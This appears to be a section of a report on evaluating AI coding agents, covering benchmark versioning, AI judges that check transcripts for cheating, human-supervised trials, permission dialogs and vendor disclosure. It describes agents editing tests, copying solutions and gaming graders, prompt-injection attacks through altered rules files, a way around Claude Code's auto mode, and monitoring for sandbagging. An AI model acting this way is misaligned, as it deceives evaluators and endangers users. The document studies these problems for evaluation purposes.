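If an attempt is missing data on cost, tokens or time, Artificial Analysis leaves it out of the average for that measure. Counting the missing value as zero would make an agent look cheaper or faster than it is. The average can still mislead if logs tend to go missing in long, expensive runs, so it would help to publish the share of attempts that have data. Artificial Analysis notes in *Coding Agent Benchmarks* that its costs use API prices, while many customers pay through subscriptions.

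The index went through eight versions between May and November 2026.

| Version | Start | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA |
| 1.2 | July | Answers had to meet every criterion to pass |
| 1.3 | July | Small changes to how answers pass or fail |
| 1.4 | August | Terminal-Bench 2.1, and zeros for reward hacking |
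| 1.5 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE 1.1 and a different judge for answers |
| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 replaced DeepSWE, and the judge for answers changed again |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a new way of calculating cost |

Composer 2.5's score of 63 came from an earlier version of the test, so it isn't comparable with a score from November. Repairing an existing test can also change scores. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed problems in 28 of 89 tasks, and the result for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%, according to Terminal-Bench (2026).

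For the latest change, Artificial Analysis regraded saved Terminal-Bench attempts with the 4.1 graders. An attempt keeps its old score if the new graders can't process it, or if the difference between its old and new scores comes from variation between grading runs. This is cheaper than running every agent again, but one column may now mix results from the old and new graders. Publishing the number of attempts that kept their old scores would show how much this matters.

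### Judges that read transcripts for cheating

The index also uses AI judges to check whether agents cheated on attempts that passed. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, reads the full transcript of every passing attempt, along with the task, its tests and the reference solution. An attempt scores zero if the agent edited the tests, wrote its own score, copied the reference solution or found the answer online. The judge's instructions are to consider "what the agent obtained, not where it connected." Agents may install packages, read documentation and even search for the solution, as long as they don't find it.

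FrontierCode first uses a rule-based scanner, which gives a zero for clear violations, such as opening the original fix, and sends less certain cases to Claude Opus 5.5.

Such judges find real cheating. CAISI used a similar tool on its own logs and found that some agents had retrieved solutions and others had gamed the grader. But judges also raise false alarms. In July 2026, Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, reported that an automated check had flagged seven of Codex's runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, but inspection cleared all seven. Scoring flagged runs as zero without inspecting them would have been unfair to Codex.

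The Terminal-Bench prompt lets the judge answer "not applicable" when there isn't enough evidence to decide, so a product with less detailed logs may again get fewer flags than it should. A tester could measure this by removing the details those logs lack from the fuller transcripts, judging the transcripts again and counting how many flags disappear.

### CursorBench and the case for realistic tasks

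Cursor tests models on its own benchmark, CursorBench, which had reached version 4.1 by early December 2026. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes how Cursor makes many of the tasks by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it. Each of these tasks pairs a real request with a solution that a developer accepted. Many tasks come from Cursor's private code, and Cursor refreshes the set every few months, so models are less likely to have seen the answers.

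The requests are also short and vague, as developers' requests often are. One is just a pasted error trace and the word "fix," according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. A request like this can have several good solutions, and prewritten tests might reject some of them, so Cursor uses AI agents as graders. Public benchmarks often avoid the problem by spelling out every requirement, which makes grading easier but the task less realistic.

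However, the requests come from a narrow group of users. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) cites Cursor researcher Sasha Rush, who explained that the company's engineers record questions they asked the model and the code they then submitted. A test built this way may be very realistic for people who write code editors but less so for someone maintaining a hospital's billing system.

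Cursor does not seem to have designed the benchmark to flatter its own model. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on an early version, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The independent index put the two models in the same order at the time. Composer scored 56.1% on version 3.2 but only 27.7% on version 4.0, where it came 69th out of 77 configurations. The tasks changed, so these figures don't show that Composer got worse. Version 4.1 no longer lists it, along with several other older models.

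New versions can also change the order of rival models. In version 4.0, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort scored 52.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at extra high effort scored 53.1%. In 4.1, Gemini led by 56.5% to 49.9%. Cursor had changed the instruction-following tasks and raised the time limit, so readers can't tell which change mattered or how much of the shift is chance. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful, but its results page doesn't give the number of tasks. If there were 200 tasks, each attempted once, a score of 65% would have a margin of error of nearly 7 points.

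The harness may also change between entries. *CursorBench* (2026), from the benchmark aggregator LLMReference, reports that Cursor attributed part of Claude Fable 5.2's score to improvements in its prompt and harness. If so, comparing that score with an older model's would partly measure those improvements.

Private tasks can leak inside a company, too. On the results page for version 3.2, Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% at high effort, and Cursor said it didn't know how much the leak had helped. The conflict of interest has since grown, because SpaceX now owns both Cursor and Grok. Cursor also sells a model that competes with the others it offers. Anthropic has called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers models from many companies, but Anthropic's are among them.

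Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also lists CursorBench scores on its website. It takes them from Cursor's public leaderboard and does not rerun the tests, so its listing does not independently confirm them.

### FrontierCode and outside runs of a seller's test

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, created FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task and divided the grading criteria into blocking and non-blocking. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion and otherwise receives a weighted score.

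One task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, so ordinary tests might have passed the change, but it failed a blocking criterion because a later edit to the function could have separated the lines. Whether this deserves a zero is a matter of judgment, and another maintainer might have accepted the change with a comment.

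Lu and colleagues took more care over grading than most benchmark designers describe. Task writers tested the grading of each task by checking whether deliberately bad solutions could pass and whether unusual but valid ones could fail. FrontierCode also checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original code, where they should fail. Cognition's claim of an 81% improvement in grading accuracy is harder to interpret, because the announcement applies the figure to false positives in one place and to all grading errors in another.

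Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the company's own model, SWE-2, scored 50.0% on version 1.1, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra among the eight models listed. On version 2.0 it scored 23.9% and came sixth, while Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. As with Composer, this is evidence against the suspicion that the company deliberately favored its own model, though Cognition could still have unknowingly chosen tasks that suit Devin's harness.

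Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also republishes Cognition's results, but Artificial Analysis runs the second version itself. The table shows what each publisher does.

| Published result | Tasks and criteria | Runs | Judge for the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench on Cursor's site | Cursor | Cursor | Cursor's choice |
| CursorBench on Epoch AI's site | Cursor | Cursor | Cursor's choice |
| FrontierCode 2.0 on Cognition's site | Cognition and maintainers | Cognition | Cognition's choice |
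| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Cognition and maintainers | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis' choice |

An outside run can catch errors in how a seller set up an agent, counted its costs or averaged its scores, but it can't fully correct for a biased choice of tasks or a criterion that rewards the seller's habits. A third of Artificial Analysis's index now depends on tasks written by Cognition, which sells its own agent, and Artificial Analysis also uses Cognition's checks for cheating. The other two components make the index less dependent on Cognition's choices, and readers can see each component's score separately.

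Public tasks let others check a score more directly by running the tasks themselves. On SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS got 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the plain Terminus-2 harness, almost the same as Anthropic's reported 51.6%. Nobody outside Cursor can run CursorBench because its tasks are private, but publishing them would let models train on the answers. Cognition's arrangement with Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks private and still gives readers a second set of runs. Cursor could try the same, but it would have to trust an evaluator with its own code, which many of the tasks contain.

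## Testing behaviour that depends on the person at the screen

Nearly all the scores discussed so far come from agents working alone, but vendors design editor agents for a developer who approves commands, corrects mistakes and changes direction partway through. Unattended tests can't show whether approval requests and warnings stop dangerous actions, because that depends on how people respond to them.

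Testers can observe real users, have a script or a second model play the user, or analyze recorded sessions. Observing real users gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive, and many developers no longer want to work without AI for a comparison.

### What an unattended test misses

Suppose two agents each solve 60 of 100 tasks alone. The first reports clearly when it is stuck, so a developer needs five minutes to take over each failed task. The second presents broken work as finished, so the developer needs an hour to find each problem. Both agents get the same score, but the developer spends about 3 hours on the first agent's 40 failures and 40 hours on the second's.

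A person can also raise the pass rate. An agent that misreads a vague request may need only a one-sentence correction, which it never gets in an unattended run. Some agents end such runs by offering more help to a user who isn't there, as METR saw with GPT-5 in Codex.

Unattended runs also replace a person's judgment with a fixed rule for approvals. A person might read the first ten requests carefully and approve the next fifty without looking.

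| Design | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | Time saved, trust, approval decisions | Expensive, and people may avoid some tasks or conditions |
| Scripted or simulated users | Comparing products under identical responses | The simulated user may be more careful than a person |
| Recorded sessions | How people use the product in ordinary work | No comparison group, and people choose when to use the agent |

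### METR's two developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, but they mostly used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

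Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Developers typically recorded their screens as they worked, and the researchers used the recordings to check whether people had followed the coin flip. They also labeled 143 hours of recordings by hand, about 29% of the total working time, noting what the developer was doing about every 10 seconds. But the 19% figure is based on developers' self-reported times.

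The trial measured the effect of allowing AI tools in early 2025, not of Cursor alone, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The models and the editor have changed so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between what people believed and what happened is still a good reason not to rely on users' own estimates.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

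METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to decline. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI would reduce the total to eight hours. But if the developer submitted only the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial would show no effect.

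Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials with fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none, but this would make it harder to recruit people who dislike working without it.

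Comparing two editors can avoid much of this problem because every participant gets an agent. But a small difference between the editors would probably still go undetected. The narrower of METR's two intervals was 24 percentage points wide, even though it came from a trial with more than 800 tasks.

### Watching developers use Cursor

Observational studies can show how people work with an agent, which a single figure for time saved can't. For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 professional developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, recruited contributors to the company's open-source projects so that participants would already know the code.

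Each session was a video call of about an hour. The developer controlled the researcher's computer remotely and explained their thinking aloud. The team recorded video, sound and the screen, then labeled the developer's actions, such as following the agent's progress, and what the developer told or asked the agent in each prompt. To check the labels, a second researcher relabeled one session without seeing the first set. Agreement was 0.92 for actions and 0.89 for prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

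Participants resolved about half of the issues. Those who worked through an issue in steps succeeded more often than those who handed the agent the whole issue at once. Participants who actively worked with the agent and refined its output also did better, though they had trouble deciding when to trust it and working with it on debugging and testing.

An unattended benchmark usually gives the agent the whole issue at once, which worked less well here than dividing it up. Such a benchmark may therefore understate what a developer and an agent can do together. But participants chose their own approach, and they may have found it easier to divide up the issues they already understood. Assigning the approach at random would help show whether dividing up an issue improves the results.

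The study also made participants work somewhat unnaturally, because they had to try to use the agent for everything and could make only small changes by hand. Thinking aloud also takes time, so Kumar and colleagues didn't analyze how long each activity took.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Sessions that people have already recorded are cheaper to study than new ones. In February 2026, METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. It calculated

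time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

METR had a language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful work. It measured the time spent with AI by counting every 10-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. Across the seven people, the estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time spent with AI.

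METR calls this a soft upper bound on the real gain, for several reasons:

- People do extra work because AI makes it cheap. In a check of eight code changes by one staff member, 3.5 were work that the person wouldn't otherwise have done.
- People use the agent where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their work.
- The staff specialize in these tasks and would often have been faster than a generic experienced engineer.
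- The model's estimates were longer than people's own in most of the 34 cases METR checked. The model also tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining.

The rest of the working day reduces the gain further. If someone spends four hours with the agent at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, they do 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a factor of 2.5. METR's way of counting time may also inflate the result, because half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing doesn't count as time with AI, but a single short message counts as 10 minutes, which has the opposite effect.

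The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average. The trials timed one task at a time, so they may have missed this kind of gain, though METR notes that the extra parallel work may be less valuable.

Surveys are even cheaper but probably less reliable. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median answer was that it made them 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, and METR suspects that knowing about the earlier trial had made them more cautious.

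### Simulated users and scripted agents

A simulated user gives every product the same replies. The simplest version is a script that follows the tester's answering rule. A language model can respond more flexibly, but it adds a second source of error. For example, the simulated airline customer often failed to end the conversation.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a model to stand in for the person who approves actions. They ran six products, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, with the same model, GLM-5.2. They planted misleading material in 23 coding tasks and checked for specific harmful effects. The attack succeeded in 29.2% of these checks when a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed permission requests, and in 95.6% when requests were approved automatically.

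A human reviewer might do much worse than Qwen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a prepared environment and didn't know which behavior the study was measuring. Partway through the session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

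Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic was testing its own feature, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own code was at risk. But in real use people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Willison (2026) finds it believable that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

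A simulated user that reads every request equally carefully will probably make approval dialogs look safer than they are. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that asking about more actions can make the outcome less safe. A tester could likewise make the simulated user less attentive as the session goes on, and should report how the result changes under different assumptions.

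Real permission decisions depend on more than tiredness. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Their decisions depended on the risk and scope of an action, whether it fit the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. Time pressure and trust affected how closely they checked the agent's work. A simulated user with one fixed rule can't reproduce much of this.

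Testers can also have real people supervise a scripted agent, so that everyone faces the same decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automatic review, and a third wrote rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid certain kinds of action.

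Participants who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less of this overreach than those who approved each action. Their rules mostly told the agent to ask for permission, which they then gave. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133. Developers may behave differently, but the study shows that the number of permission requests alone is a poor measure of protection.

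In its own study, Anthropic replaced a permission request, which an outsider can't easily do inside a closed editor. An outsider could instead build a mock-up of the permission dialog, or write tasks that reliably lead the agent to ask to run a particular harmless command. A mock-up gives more control, but it can become outdated when the vendor changes the real dialog.

### Safety features outside the model

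An API test can show how often a model requests a dangerous command, but not how often the product would run it, because the harness may block the command or ask the user first.

Zhu and colleagues measured this difference by changing one setting at a time while keeping the model the same. The table shows the average changes across products, in percentage points.

| Setting turned on | Attack success | Legitimate work completed |
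|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | +66.4 | +18.3 |
| Command allowlist | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| Command blocklist | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Network isolation | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |
| Marking the project as untrusted | −35.0 | −20.0 |

An allowlist limits which commands the agent can run, or run without asking, and a blocklist forbids particular ones. The rows can't be used to rank the settings, because Zhu and colleagues tested each one on different tasks. But they show why a security test should also measure the effect on ordinary work. For example, all the loss of legitimate work in the last row came from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in all 40 runs with an untrusted project. This prevents attacks, but most users would probably turn the setting off.

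The wording of an approval request is also part of the product. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most requests show a raw command on one line, while requests to approve a plan or file edit give more information. This may help explain why, according to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 of 290 reports involved approval requests that didn't make a command's effects clear, and 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

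Automatic reviewers also differ in what information they use. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code read the user's messages and the requested actions but not the results of earlier actions. Codex's reviewer also reads shortened results and can look things up. A tester who runs the same model through an API tests it without any of these reviewers.

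Anthropic doesn't offer Claude Code's auto mode separately or publish its code, so *Ajar* (2026) tested it inside Claude Code, using the system instructions to make the agent propose particular actions. When *Ajar* put the instructions in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because it took them as the user's wishes. The agent also never proposed some of the actions, so auto mode had nothing to judge in those cases.

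Results can also depend heavily on the type of danger. A product may stop an obviously destructive command but still let an agent cancel a colleague's job. In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues) tested auto mode on 128 tasks that were deliberately vague about what the agent could change, such as which jobs to cancel. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 89%, because Anthropic tested a later version on clearly dangerous commands.

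Default settings matter because many users never change them. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 products and could confirm 205 safety mechanisms, 109 of which were off by default. Testing with every protection on would therefore overstate how safe a typical customer is.

Defaults can also change during a study. Anthropic announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default on some plans from August 14, 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 later extended the auto mode default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

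Not everyone uses the default setting. Before the August change, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Testers should cover at least the default setting and the most permissive one in common use.

### Outside security tests of editors

Most outside security tests of editors have studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a project file or a web page. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot in mid-2025 with 314 different attacks. A script opened each editor, loaded a project with an altered rules file, submitted an ordinary coding request and recorded the commands the agent ran.

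Across five projects, 67% to 84% of the attacks succeeded against Cursor's automatic model setting. The results also depended on the editor. With Claude 4 Sonnet on one project, 69.1% of attacks succeeded in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, so testing the model alone would not have shown this 17-point difference. The lowest rate was 41.1%, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers turned off approval requests in both editors so that they could automate the runs. Their results therefore apply to developers who let the agent run commands freely, and don't show how many attacks a person would have stopped. They ran each test once and counted some incomplete attacks as successes, though a manual check found that about 90% of the attacks they counted as successes had fully worked. The products have changed a great deal since then, so the percentages no longer describe them.

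They reported their findings to the vendors but don't describe the replies. They also contributed a fix for a separate flaw in an open-source coding agent. They note that vendors had acknowledged similar weaknesses in Claude Code and Copilot, including some that let commands run before the product asked whether the user trusted the project.

Zhu and colleagues' more recent test includes Copilot but not Cursor, because they ran only products whose source code they could inspect. They rated Cursor's settings from its documentation instead. They couldn't determine 53% of the ratings for closed-source products, compared with 16% for open-source ones.

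Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run 10 times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's similar mode. OpenAI released a new version of that mode shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figure may already have been out of date.

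Zero successes in 720 attempts would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence if the attempts were independent. But repeated runs of one scenario tend to have the same result, and if only the 72 scenarios are independent, the limit would be about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like these, and a determined attacker would try something new. The test also used a shared browser connection without either company's own browser protections, so it didn't measure the complete products.

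### Reporting attended and unattended results

Testers should report attended and unattended results separately, because an average of the two doesn't show how the agent performs in either condition. For example, testers might report that an agent solved 48 of 80 tasks alone with automatic approval, and that developers using the default permissions solved 62 of 80 similar tasks with a median of one correction and six minutes of attention per task. The same developer shouldn't do a task both ways, because they would remember the solution the second time.

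An attended result should also state:

- the permission mode, whether it was the default for that version and plan, and any allowlist or blocklist;
- how many requests the person approved and refused;
- how many questions they answered and corrections they gave, with examples;
- any code they edited themselves, and any runs they stopped or restarted;
- the time they spent on the task, including reading and checking;
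- their experience with the editor and the project, and what they knew about the purpose of the test.

The kind of help the user gives the agent matters as much as the amount. Approving a routine command gives the agent no information, while pointing out the faulty function may solve half the task. Testers should say whether the user was a person, a script or a model, and publish the script or the model's instructions.

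Testers should report the same details for security results, along with the share of legitimate work completed under each setting. If approval requests are part of the claimed protection, the tester should include some dangerous actions late in long sessions, when people are likely to be paying less attention.

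## What vendors disclose and what access evaluators need from them

Only the vendor can provide some of what a tester needs, such as a frozen build or a record of which model answered each request. Few vendors publish much about how they test their agents. Vendors that give evaluators deeper access usually keep some control over what the evaluators can publish, and testers who work without permission risk losing their accounts.

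### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by December 31, 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from release date to emergency stops, using websites, documentation, papers and emails with developers. They did not test the agents.

Eight of the fields covered safety, evaluation and social impact, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), while only about 8% of entries in the other fields were empty. The gaps were largest for agents that automate business tasks, with 66% of safety fields empty, and smallest for chat applications with tools (44%), a group that includes Claude Code. Developers may have done testing for some of the empty fields and kept the results private.

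Only four of the 30 agents had a system card, a developer's report on testing and safeguards, that covered the agent and not just the underlying model. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the paper's case studies counts only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers could document third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

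Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. This reflects how much Anthropic published and doesn't show that Claude Code is safer than the others.

Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% replied in some form, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. A tester who asks a vendor about routing or server instructions should probably plan for getting no answer.

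The Index leaves out products that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. It includes Claude Code because people can use it for general tasks through the terminal. This rule would presumably exclude most agents built into code editors, so the 56% figure may not apply to them. The closest evidence on coding products comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found similar gaps when rating the safety settings of closed-source products.

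Responsibility for an editor's agent is often split between companies, which makes disclosure harder to interpret. Anthropic can document how a Claude model responds to dangerous requests, but Cursor decides which commands its harness runs without asking the user. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators who see only the model's documentation may get false assurance. Developers of seven of the 30 agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI, had published their harness or framework code, so a tester can check at least that layer without the vendor's help.

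### What the terms of use allow

Several ordinary parts of an outside test can break a vendor's terms of use. A tester may want to operate the product with a script, publish scores, read the product's network traffic or attack its safeguards. Permission for one doesn't imply permission for the others.

In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms barred access by bots or scripts except with an API key or where Anthropic explicitly permitted it. They also barred reverse engineering, or working out how a product is built by taking it apart or analyzing its behavior. Since Anthropic documents a headless mode for Claude Code, a tester who uses that mode with an API key has a fairly strong case that the terms allow it. A tester who scripts clicks through the app on a personal subscription has a weaker case.

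OpenAI's consumer terms from the same period barred users from extracting output automatically, getting around rate limits or bypassing safety measures. They also barred attempts to discover the source code or underlying components of its services, except where the law protects such attempts. Codex has its own scripted mode, so the ban on automatic extraction presumably doesn't rule out normal use of that mode. But using a debugging proxy to identify a hidden model, as Fynn did with Composer 2, could conflict with a clause like the one on underlying components.

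GitHub is more permissive toward security research. Since 2019, it has promised not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays people who report security flaws. The promise covers only the products and flaws within the program's scope, and GitHub can't give permission on behalf of another company whose model or server is involved. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 18 had a bug bounty or another vulnerability reporting program. Such programs suit someone who has found a way to steal files through an editor, but they are less useful for studying how often an agent presents broken work as finished, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

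Some software contracts also restrict publication of performance tests. Database companies have long used such restrictions, known as DeWitt clauses after a computer scientist whose benchmark results angered Oracle. Testers should check both the business agreement and the consumer terms for such a clause, since the two can differ, and save a dated copy of each before the first run. Cursor's documentation invites developers to run its agent from scripts, but that doesn't mean they may inspect its traffic or attack its safeguards.

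A vendor could sue a tester for breach of contract, or argue that the tester had accessed its computers without authorization. Few academic groups could easily afford to defend such a case, so a university's lawyers may stop a study before anyone threatens to sue. The more immediate danger is probably that the vendor will suspend the tester's account, which it can do without going to court. Opening a second account to continue may break the terms again.

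A suspension partway through a study also limits what a tester can conclude. Suppose a tester plans to run 1,000 tasks once each and loses the account after 400. With a pass rate of about 60%, the margin of error grows from 3 percentage points to nearly 5. If the tester ran the tasks in random order, the completed ones are still a reasonable sample of the full set. But if the ordinary tasks came first and the security tasks triggered the suspension, most of the security results are missing.

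Asking for permission reduces the legal risk, but it tells the vendor that a test is coming. A tester can limit this problem by asking for written permission to do a type of testing over several months, without giving exact dates, tasks or accounts. This may not work for attacks on safeguards, because the vendor may need to know which account to exempt from its abuse checks.

### An evaluation that needed OpenAI's approval

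In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that OpenAI had made for its Codex coding agent. METR wanted to know whether continued development of such models could soon pose severe risks, such as agents that greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI gave METR early access to the model, let it see some of the model's reasoning, and answered questions that no outsider could check alone.

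METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. METR understood informally that the reviewers would check only for confidential information, and says the review did not change its conclusions. It could freely publish the parts that depended only on access that had since become public, but OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

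A vendor's right to block a report matters even if the vendor never uses it, because readers can't tell whether any reports were blocked. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, four of them unfavorable, and vendors block two of those four. Of the eight reports the public sees, 25% would be unfavorable, instead of 40%. Evaluators could let readers see that reports are missing by announcing each evaluation when it begins, as medical researchers do when they register clinical trials.

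The schedule shows why a tester needs an agreement about versions as well as publication. OpenAI gave METR an early version of the model on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 it told METR that the second version was final, but the next day it said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. An agreement to supply a frozen build should therefore specify what happens if the build is faulty, including who pays for new runs and whether the deadline moves.

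METR could read the model's reasoning, but not under zero data retention, so a tester with private tasks would have had to choose between seeing the reasoning and keeping the tasks out of OpenAI's storage. METR analyzed 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, partly to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. An automated monitor flagged seven transcripts, and human reviewers found that all seven were false alarms. METR called this a limited sample and hoped to examine the reasoning from all its main runs in future evaluations.

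Some of the questions concerned OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any techniques known to greatly improve the model's performance. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. The statements are specific enough for readers to hold OpenAI to them, but they are weaker evidence than a training record or an independent experiment.

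Despite this access, the evaluation provides more evidence about the model than about Codex. METR got its main result, a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, by running the model through an API in its own harness. In preliminary runs on a somewhat different set of tasks, the estimated time horizon with the Codex harness was less than an hour. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different way of working. Evaluators who want to make claims about an editor have to ask for access to its harness too, which deep access to the model doesn't provide.

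### Deeper access at Anthropic

METR's work with several companies in 2026 shows that evaluators can negotiate better terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR also told readers that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

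METR criticized Anthropic even though it had to negotiate access. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. The survey behind the conclusion was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because it had other evidence, including its own evaluations.

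In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's evidence. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept their conclusions. Readers can see the full review but can't check all the evidence it relied on.

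Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace and equipment at Anthropic and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff do. Anthropic gave up the right to veto findings, but it can still require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them.

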